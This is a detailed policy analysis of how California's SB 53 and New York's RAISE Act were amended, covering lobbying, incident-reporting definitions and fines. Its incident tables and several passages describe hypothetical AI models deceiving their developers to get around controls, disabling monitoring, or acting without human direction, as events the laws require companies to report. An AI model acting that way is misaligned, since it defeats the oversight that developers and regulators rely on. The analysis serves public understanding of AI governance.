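These items were among the most useful for judging whether a company's testing was serious. A company can write in a summary that an outside firm tested its model without mentioning that the firm had only three days.

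The public may not know about models that a company uses only internally. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The final text requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

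The trade groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary, that hackers might steal them from the state, and that the Working Group had warned against "this level of disclosure". The last claim overstates the passage they quoted, which advises care in revealing concrete weaknesses before anyone can fix them. A confidential summary for a state agency does not reveal those weaknesses to the public. The main drawback of confidentiality is that journalists and academics, whom the Working Group considered important for noticing harm, will not see the assessments.

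Lawmakers went further on contractors than the coalition had asked in July. The coalition had argued that calling contractors "employees" could confuse their status under other laws, and it suggested protecting both groups under a new term, "covered person". Lawmakers instead chose "covered employee", which includes only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections therefore don't cover an engineer in another department who comes across a danger, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

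The committee's staff pointed out that auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) at outside firms had lost protection. Anthropic had sought a similar change to SB 1047 in 2024, and the Working Group had taken no side. The July text had also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. That ban and the audit requirement were both cut, so the people best placed to contradict a company's account of its own model lost a guaranteed role and a protected way to speak.

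The attorney general lost the power to redefine who the bill covers. The coalition had said in July that the office lacked expertise and should not have "unfettered" authority, and it raised the idea of an annual review by legislators instead. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. It may suggest replacing computing power with a measure of what models can do, which the Working Group would have favored. However, the recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes another bill, whereas the Working Group had wanted a mechanism that could keep up with the technology.

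### Critical safety incidents before and after

The July text had four kinds of critical safety incident, and the privacy committee had added a fifth. The September text went back to four and narrowed most of them.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access, tampering or theft | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm when such a risk becomes real | The same wording, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
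| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, injury or property damage | Only death or bodily injury counts |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The same, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Danger threshold | A model crosses one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time | Removed |

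The most important change concerns model weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag" that authorities should know about because it can lead to injuries later.

Under the final text, a developer that discovers a theft of its model does not have to report it until somebody is hurt. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the theft alone does not count as one. The developer may never find out that a stolen copy was used in a later attack, since the thieves are unlikely to say which model they used. This category of incident may therefore almost never produce a report.

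There is a reasonable case for some narrowing. The Working Group had advised starting with a short list of reportable harms, and "unauthorized access" could have included an employee who opened the wrong file. But lawmakers could have fixed that by limiting the category to theft and tampering. Few companies have frontier models, so such reports probably would not have overwhelmed the state. The Working Group had also praised reporting systems in other fields for collecting near misses, which a rule that requires injury leaves out.

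The San Francisco Public Press (2026), whose later reporting had a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, wrote that the change had turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". That criticism is right about stolen weights but overlooks deception. If a model disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer has to report it even if nobody has been hurt. The developer makes the first judgement about how much the risk has increased, so it has some room to decide that an embarrassing episode does not qualify. New York later copied the California definition.

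The new wording also affects the 24-hour deadline for emergencies. In both July and September, the privacy committee's staff illustrated this rule with a developer that discovers its model has helped someone develop a biological weapon. If nobody has used the weapon yet, this example does not clearly fit any category in the final text. No one has stolen the weights, the developer has not lost control, the model has not deceived the developer and no harm has occurred. SB 53 may therefore not require the company to call the police, though a responsible one would do so anyway.

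### What the fines punish

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, however much the model cost to train, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation at 10 percent of the training cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model and $100 million for a $1 billion one.

The $1 million fine can apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It would be negligible for much larger companies such as Google and Meta.

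The two bills punished different conduct, however. Under SB 1047, the state could generally fine a developer only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine even if no one has been hurt. Morrison Foerster lists the violations as failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own safety plan.

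Under SB 53, a developer could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish or follow its plan, making false statements or failing to report on time, even if no one is hurt. A developer that met these requirements would owe no fine under SB 53 even if its model contributed to a disaster that killed 1,000 people. The San Francisco Public Press misread this part of the law, describing the $1 million as the maximum penalty for causing an event that kills or injures 50 people and calculating a price of $20,000 per life. Victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and the $1 million does not limit what a court could award them.

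The reduction from $10 million is also less simple than it sounds, because the July text had different maximums for different violations:

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
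| First knowing violation that creates such a risk | $1 million | $1 million |
| Later knowing violations that create such a risk | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell only for companies that repeatedly and knowingly endangered people. For lesser violations it rose tenfold or a hundredfold, although a court has to consider severity and would presumably not impose $1 million for a report that was a day late. The trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

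A $1 million fine may be enough to enforce the duties to publish and report. Writing a document costs a large company little, and few would accept a fine and bad publicity to avoid it. But following a safety plan can be expensive. If a company's plan calls for another month of testing before release, and the delay would cost it $50 million in sales, paying the fine would be much cheaper. The July text had the same weakness for a first violation, but it let the state threaten repeat offenders with fines of up to $10 million.

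### What the trade groups did not get

The September letter thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and then asked for more. Some of its requests dated from July. Lawmakers did not grant:

- a right to correct any violation within 60 days before the state could impose a fine
- a flexible deadline for incident reports, although a developer can now file within 15 days and amend the report later
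- a clear statement that a developer has no duties for a model that unconnected companies have substantially modified
- permission to leave out confidential information without justifying the redaction
- an end to special whistleblower rules for AI companies
- a limit on enforcement to material failures.

The trade groups lost ground on the right to correct violations, because the final text dropped the July version's 30-day correction period along with its lowest tier of fines. They got part of what they wanted on false statements. In July the coalition had asked for a ban only on intentional or reckless ones, while the final text exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore still be in breach if an executive carelessly makes a baseless claim about safety, even if the executive sincerely believes it.

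Some amendments made the bill stricter. The final text expressly requires large developers to comply with their safety plans, where the July text required them to "implement" the plans. Developers must review the plans every year and describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow them. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, so a high-revenue parent company cannot avoid the main duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

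The lower casualty figure in the definition of catastrophe also stayed in the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had printed the change from 100 people to 50 in July, although the San Francisco Public Press dated it to the September amendments. The change seems to have begun with Bauer-Kahan, who told Wiener at a hearing that she did not know where he would "get a hundred". Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later explained that "we had to pick a number".

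These additions fit policy learning, which should sometimes produce stricter rules. The decision to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services fits too, since the committee's staff had asked in July whether the attorney general was the right official to handle an emergency. But most of the additions concern a company's own paperwork and procedures. They do not make up for the loss of audits and protection for outside testers, who could have checked whether the paperwork was accurate.

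### Who took part in the changes

The governor's office and advocacy groups, as well as companies, took part in the talks behind the amendments. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that Wiener had also talked with TechNet, which signed both of the trade groups' letters. Wiener said in an interview on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details after the end-of-session rush.

Anthropic was the company most openly involved. After Newsom signed the bill, its co-founder Jack Clark told KQED that the company was proud to have worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". According to the San Francisco Public Press, state filings show that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying to influence the law, a modest sum for such a company and a fifth of the maximum fine for one violation. The spending is poor evidence about particular amendments, because the money could have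 gone toward supporting the bill, weakening it, or both.

In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic already published such information and would benefit if its rivals had to do the same, so it had a commercial reason to want the disclosure duties to survive. That is not evidence of how the company felt about losing the audits.

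CalMatters reported that OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted federal lawmakers to set a national policy. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued that California should treat a company as compliant if it followed federal or international frameworks. The final text contains a limited version of this idea, which excludes international frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules or guidance as meeting California's standard if they are at least as strict and address catastrophic risk.

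This clause could have come from OpenAI, Newsom or Anthropic. OpenAI sent its letter to the governor, whose office helped with the final amendments. Newsom himself wanted federal action, and his signing statement described California as "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". Anthropic also preferred federal rules.

Other companies were less vocal. Google took no public position. Meta, which had launched a political fund to resist AI regulation, called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the final bill. Even so, the amendments may have reduced the pressure on Newsom to veto it.

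The documents that could show who asked for each change are not public. The San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry representatives during the revisions, but Wiener did not respond and officials in the legislature refused to release them. The refusal appears to have been legal, because California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence. The newspaper's broader claim that industry lobbying produced the cuts is therefore based on their timing and on public statements by companies and trade groups. That evidence is fairly strong for the definitions and the detail of disclosures, where the trade groups' requests closely match the final text. It is much weaker for the audits, which neither of the trade groups' letters mentioned.

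## The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, and the lobbying that followed

When Wiener broadened SB 53 in July 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced it on 5 March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version three weeks later. Both houses passed it on 12 June. Unlike SB 53, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The state could fine a developer for breaking that ban before anyone was hurt, which the final SB 1047 would not have allowed.

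Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and had worked at the data analysis company Palantir and several start-ups. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He sent the leading companies a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and some replied in detail. The bill he introduced in March may already have included changes that companies wanted.

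### Whom the June text covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for the final training runs of such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

A company's revenue did not affect whether the RAISE Act covered it. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, which people in the field believe is training large models without earning much from them. SB 53's main duties don't apply to such a company until its revenue passes $500 million.

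The bill also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million in computing power and was made by knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output so that it gains similar abilities. Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the clause was meant to catch companies such as DeepSeek. It would not have done so reliably, because the bill still covered only developers that had spent $100 million in total. A company that only distilled other firms' models, at $6 million each, would have had to train 17 of them before the bill covered it.

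### Safety plans and the release ban

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either agency could ask for a fuller version, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

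The plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. A company that followed a weak plan could therefore have broken the law, whereas SB 53 arguably allows companies to follow such a plan.

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

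The bill required a developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and it banned deployment if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban did not depend on the company's own tests finding such a risk, although Transformer described it that way. The attorney general could have argued that a release was illegal even if the developer's tests had found nothing, for example because the tests were poor. "Deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a dangerous model that the developer never released to the public.

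The attorney general could enforce these duties by seeking a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, depending on severity. The state did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. The bill created no liability for the harm itself and expressly barred private citizens from suing under it, though other laws still applied.

The main difficulty was the word "unreasonable", which the bill did not define. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". California's Working Group had found that tests for dangerous capabilities were still crude, so a developer could have faced a large fine for an honest misjudgement.

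### Incidents that developers had to report

The bill required a developer to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. Critical harm itself counted as one. So did four other kinds of event, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, accidental release, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
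- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model.

If hackers copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus, the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours of learning of the theft or having good reason to believe it had happened. The final text of SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until it has led to a death or injury.

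The requirement for evidence of increased risk would probably have excluded trivial cases, such as an employee opening the wrong file. California's lawmakers could have used similar wording instead of requiring that someone be hurt. The New York definition was still vague in places, since "unauthorized use" might include use by any customer who broke the terms of service.

Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the provision on stolen weights was meant "to close a loophole". The newspaper presented it as a response to California's weaker rule, but Bores's bill already contained the same wording in March 2025, six months before California's lawmakers added the condition about death or injury.

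### What lawmakers removed before the vote

*A 6453* (2025), a record from the legislation tracker Open States, dates the Assembly's two amended versions to 16 May and 9 June. The Senate printed its amended versions on 3 and 9 June (Open States, 2025). Lawmakers had therefore made all their cuts at least three days before the vote. The table compares the bill as Bores introduced it (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the version that passed.

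| Subject | Introduced in March | Passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None |
| Companies training their first frontier model | Must publish a safety plan before training | Must publish one before deployment |
| Maximum fines | 5 percent of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
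| Harm that a person causes with a model | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
| Contracts that shift a developer's liability to users | Void | No rule |
| Safety incidents | Events showing increased risk | The same events, and critical harm itself |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
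| Release ban | Included | Unchanged |

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains the removal of the audits only by citing concerns about their cost and effectiveness, and does not name anyone who raised them. The concerns had some merit, because Bores's first version required audits as soon as the law took effect, which was 90 days after signing, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. Lawmakers could have postponed the audits, as California's Assembly privacy committee did a month later, but they dropped them.

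Lawmakers also deleted a requirement that safety plans be specific enough for the developer or an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. An auditor would have needed that detail most, but it would also have helped the attorney general.

Bores said he removed the whistleblower section because his office believed that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. If that was right, the cut made little difference to most workers. But the deleted section would have expressly protected people who warned of a serious risk when their employer had broken no law, and a worker who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000.

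The change lowered the maximum fine for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing power and raised it for those that had spent less. For a first violation, the maximum for a developer that had spent $1 billion fell from $50 million in the March text to $10 million in the June text. For a developer that had just passed $100 million, it doubled from $5 million to $10 million.

Industry groups had asked for at least some of these changes. R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), a coalition letter sent in May, objected to fines based on spending on computing power and to holding developers responsible for misuse by others. The June text dropped percentage fines and made it harder to attribute other people's crimes to a developer. The letter may plausibly have had some influence, but the sponsors may have had their own reasons, such as fixed fines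 being easier to calculate.

### The arguments about the bill

The trade groups still wanted Hochul to veto the bill after these concessions. NetChoice, an association of technology companies, asked her to do so on 17 June in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025). The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also called for a veto, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

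Several opponents argued that the bill blamed developers for what other people did with their models. The May coalition compared this to making a carmaker answer for every accident on the road. Gounardes also used cars, but to defend the bill. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The June text was closer to his comparison, because it did not hold developers responsible for crimes they could not have foreseen or prevented.

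The Computer & Communications Industry Association also complained that the bill would take away the legal protections developers use to manage this risk. This complaint seems to refer to the March text's ban on contracts that shift liability to users, which lawmakers had already removed. The association's argument about open models was stronger, because the June text required developers to test whether modifications could increase the risk of critical harm, including ones they couldn't control. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and researchers, warned legislative leaders two days before the vote that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre for AI.

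The American Innovators Network said on a campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, that such rules would impose "crushing costs on startups". Few startups have spent $100 million training frontier models, so the bill would have placed no direct duties on most of the companies the group claimed to defend. It could have affected them indirectly if a large developer withheld a model they relied on.

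The coalition also called the bill premature, and the Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency". Gounardes's office pointed to OpenAI's own warning about biological threats, and noted that many companies had already promised to write safety plans. Bores argued that without a legal minimum, competition would tempt companies to take shortcuts on those plans. His argument is a good reason to require the plans, but a weaker defence of the release ban, because unreasonable risk is difficult to judge.

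Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was more specific. He called the bill "overly broad/unclear", according to the magazine Dazed, and objected that a company would have no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before facing penalties. He was right that the bill had no correction period, though the attorney general could have chosen to warn a company first. Lawmakers could have fixed this by adding a short grace period for paperwork, without changing the release ban or the 72-hour deadline.

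NetChoice also objected that the bill could violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, and that it would add to a patchwork of conflicting state laws. The First Amendment objection would apply equally to SB 53, which also makes developers publish safety plans. Both sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better than separate state laws. But Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists".

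The argument against a patchwork of state laws became more useful to companies once Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, because opponents who wanted uniform rules could now ask New York to copy California's law. Until then, they had mostly asked it to pass no law at all. By December, AI companies and start-ups were urging major changes to the RAISE Act and suggesting that it follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

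### Public support

The bill had broad support in Albany and outside it. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) described strong bipartisan backing in both houses. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour. Supporters included trade unions, some start-ups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. On 12 December more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, according to a report in The Verge quoted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns to regulate technology companies.

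Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press both reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. Neither said who conducted the poll, who paid for it or how the question was worded. Few people would have known the details of the RAISE Act, so the answers probably depended heavily on how the pollster described it. The letters are not a representative sample, because advocacy groups often organise them, but they do show that legislators received far more written support than opposition before the vote.

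### Lobbying and advertising

The American Innovators Network ran the best-documented campaign against the bill. Transformer used state disclosure records and advertising data to trace its activity in 2025:

- contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms, for work in Albany and across the state
- almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June
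- between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from June to early August, which appeared about 2 million times.

One lobbying contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The group also sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect. These sums are small for a venture capital firm with billions of dollars to invest, and not all of the money went towards the RAISE Act, since some of the contracts and advertisements also concerned other New York bills.

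Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill directly. One of its partners, Anjney Midha, called it "yet another stupid, stupid state-level AI bill" that would hurt the US while its rivals raced ahead. Bores said the firm had pressed lawmakers to oppose the bill. He also told Transformer that some Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits when he circulated drafts, and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

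After Bores announced in October that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, a super PAC called Leading the Future began working to defeat him. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Dayen reported that the group had promised to spend $100 million nationwide on the 2026 midterm elections. The reports do not give the amount it spent against Bores in 2025.

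In the second week of December, a group affiliated with Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores, attacking him over the RAISE Act and saying the law would "crush innovation" and cost jobs. The primary was still many months away, so Lapowsky suggested the ad might also have been aimed at Hochul, who was deciding what to do with the bill that week.

### Hochul's fundraising and her decision

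Supporters and opponents of the bill both raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser that brought in about $250,000, according to New York Times reporting cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, president of the New York technology industry group Tech:NYC. Conway and Tech:NYC had both opposed the bill. The reports give no total for the San Francisco event.

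New York's legislature customarily sends a bill to the governor only when she asks for it, and the Senate did not deliver the RAISE Act until 9 December, almost six months after it passed. Unnamed sources told Dayen that the governor had let it wait to get as much as possible from both sides. On the day it arrived, she proposed replacing its entire text with language largely from SB 53.

An anonymous source who had seen the proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but this was a guess. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions, a standard denial from a governor's office. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. His account is good evidence that they lobbied hard, but it does not show what persuaded Hochul.

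Hochul might have sought changes without the campaign. MultiState estimated that she had negotiated amendments to roughly one in seven of the bills she received, more than any earlier governor, and by December she could copy SB 53, a recent law from California, another large Democratic state. Her proposal did move toward what opponents had requested. Tech:NYC had told The New York Times that it wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely. But Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with lawmakers the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Hochul's proposal had removed that wording too.

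## How the RAISE Act was rewritten to follow California, December 2025 to March 2026

On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the legislature a proposal to replace the RAISE Act's wording with SB 53's. She had eleven days left to sign or veto the bill. One of the two people who had seen the document summed up her message as "Take it or leave it," according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

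According to MultiState, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused. The bill would also have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as Andrews explained in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described an initial stalemate, in which Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and the sponsors could not accept weakening the bill so much. They settled the following week, and she signed on Friday 19 December, a day before her deadline.

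Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that lawmakers would replace most of it in the new year. In her approval memo, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications". The chapter amendment that made these changes, S8828 (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026)), repeals the June text and substitutes a new one. The San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the new text, more than twice the length of the law it replaced.

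Gounardes introduced S8828 on 8 January 2026. The same day, Newsom said in his State of the State address that New York had "adopted our approach".

The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Gounardes's spokesman had told the San Francisco Public Press that if lawmakers missed that date, they were not doing their jobs correctly. The amendment reached Hochul a day late, on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March, so for eight days New York appears to have had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The amendment moved the law's start to 1 January 2027.

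### The June bill, Hochul's proposal and the final law

The table compares the June bill, Hochul's first proposal and the final law. The proposal is known only from accounts by people who saw it or took part in the talks, so parts of its column are blank.

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal, as reported | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
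| Distilled models | Count as frontier models above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule | No special rule |
| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten subjects |
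| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events showing an increased risk of it | California's harm-based definition | California's four kinds, three of which require harm |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The attorney general can seek them | Not reported | Not mentioned |
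| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Not reported | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Hochul's version no longer required companies to report "security incidents", but City & State reported that it gave them 15 days to do so. City & State's account is more likely, because the California text she borrowed contains a reporting duty. Axios's source may have meant that companies would no longer have to report events such as a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

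Hochul kept nearly all her proposed changes to the strictest parts of the June bill. Suppose again that a company's tests suggest its new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The June bill required the company to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred it from releasing the model if the risk remained unreasonable. Under the final law, the company has to publish a summary of its tests and follow its own safety plan, and it can release the model if that plan permits.

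The state also lost some of its means of stopping such a release. The June bill expressly let the attorney general ask a judge to intervene, while the penalties section of S8828 mentions only fines. The law leaves existing remedies in place, so she may still be able to get a court order another way. S8828 also dropped the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan.

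The revenue threshold matters most for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a company that had spent $2 billion training frontier models. Under the final law, the same company has only the lighter duties of California's lower tier if its revenue is below $500 million, and the fines for breaking them do not apply to it.

Some of the text that came from California was stricter than what it replaced:

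- The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.
- A model now counts as a frontier model because of the computing power used to train it, whatever that cost, and the total includes later fine-tuning by the developer.
- Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
- A careless false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law, whereas the June bill punished only knowing ones.
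- A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Apart from the emergency alert, these additions mostly concern what companies disclose, and none restores the state's power to object to a release.

Lawmakers removed third-party audits and whistleblower protection from the bill before the June vote, not during the December talks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes their loss to the chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual audit among the act's requirements, but neither the June text nor the final law contains one.

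### What the sponsors gained beyond California's law

The sponsors' smallest gains were in wording, where they replaced "approaches" with "handles" and added "in detail". A company could describe its approach to biological risk in a paragraph about its values, but to describe in detail how it handles that risk, it arguably has to name the tests it runs and say what it does with the results. The attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so the change gives her a better argument against a vague plan, though it does not let her object to a detailed plan that is weak.

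The new office is a larger gain. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already collects cyber incident reports from the financial companies it regulates. The office will receive the incident reports and risk summaries, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report with recommended changes to the law. Fees on large developers will fund it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives similar reports but has no comparable power to make rules, according to Cooley.

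Lobbyists for the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had also backed SB 53, called the deal a "historic win" for their client in Monday Morning Memo's *Decision Time* (2025) and said the office was perhaps the most important part. Lobbyists have an incentive to praise their own work, but the office is important because it can add to the law without another vote. S8828 allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what followed an incident.

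The office could try to use this power to make companies report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. A developer would answer that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition of an incident and that an agency cannot undo that choice. Nobody knows how a court would decide.

The ownership disclosures have no counterpart in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. It must renew the statement at least every two years. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 percent or more, and many such companies will have none.

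The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and added this condition on operating a frontier model, which applies regardless of the model's risk. The disclosures may help the state see who controls a company, but they don't show whether its models are safe. The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register.

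The sponsors also tripled the maximum fine for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine noted reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million.

New York has since committed some resources to carrying out the law. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review companies' safety plans. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a unit for enforcing AI laws, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The June bill would have given the work to two existing agencies and created no specialist staff.

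Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". At the time, that was a fair description of its deadlines, fines and regulator's powers. But California protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, and the RAISE Act contains no such protection.

### Why a shorter deadline matters less when fewer events count

The sponsors' best-known victory was keeping the 72-hour reporting deadline. The deadline applies only to events that a company must report, and S8828 took its definition of those events from California.

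Suppose thieves copy the weights of a powerful model on 1 March and the developer discovers this the same day. In June, someone uses the copy in an attack that injures people. Under the June 2025 bill, the developer would have had to tell the state by 4 March if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or injury, so the developer doesn't have to report it before the attack. After the attack, the developer has 72 hours to report from when it has good reason to believe its stolen model was involved, but it may never learn that it was.

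In this example, New York's deadline gets a report to the state up to 12 days sooner than California's, but the definition delays that report by three months or prevents it. The state most needs the warning between the theft and the attack, when it could still alert other agencies or help trace the thieves.

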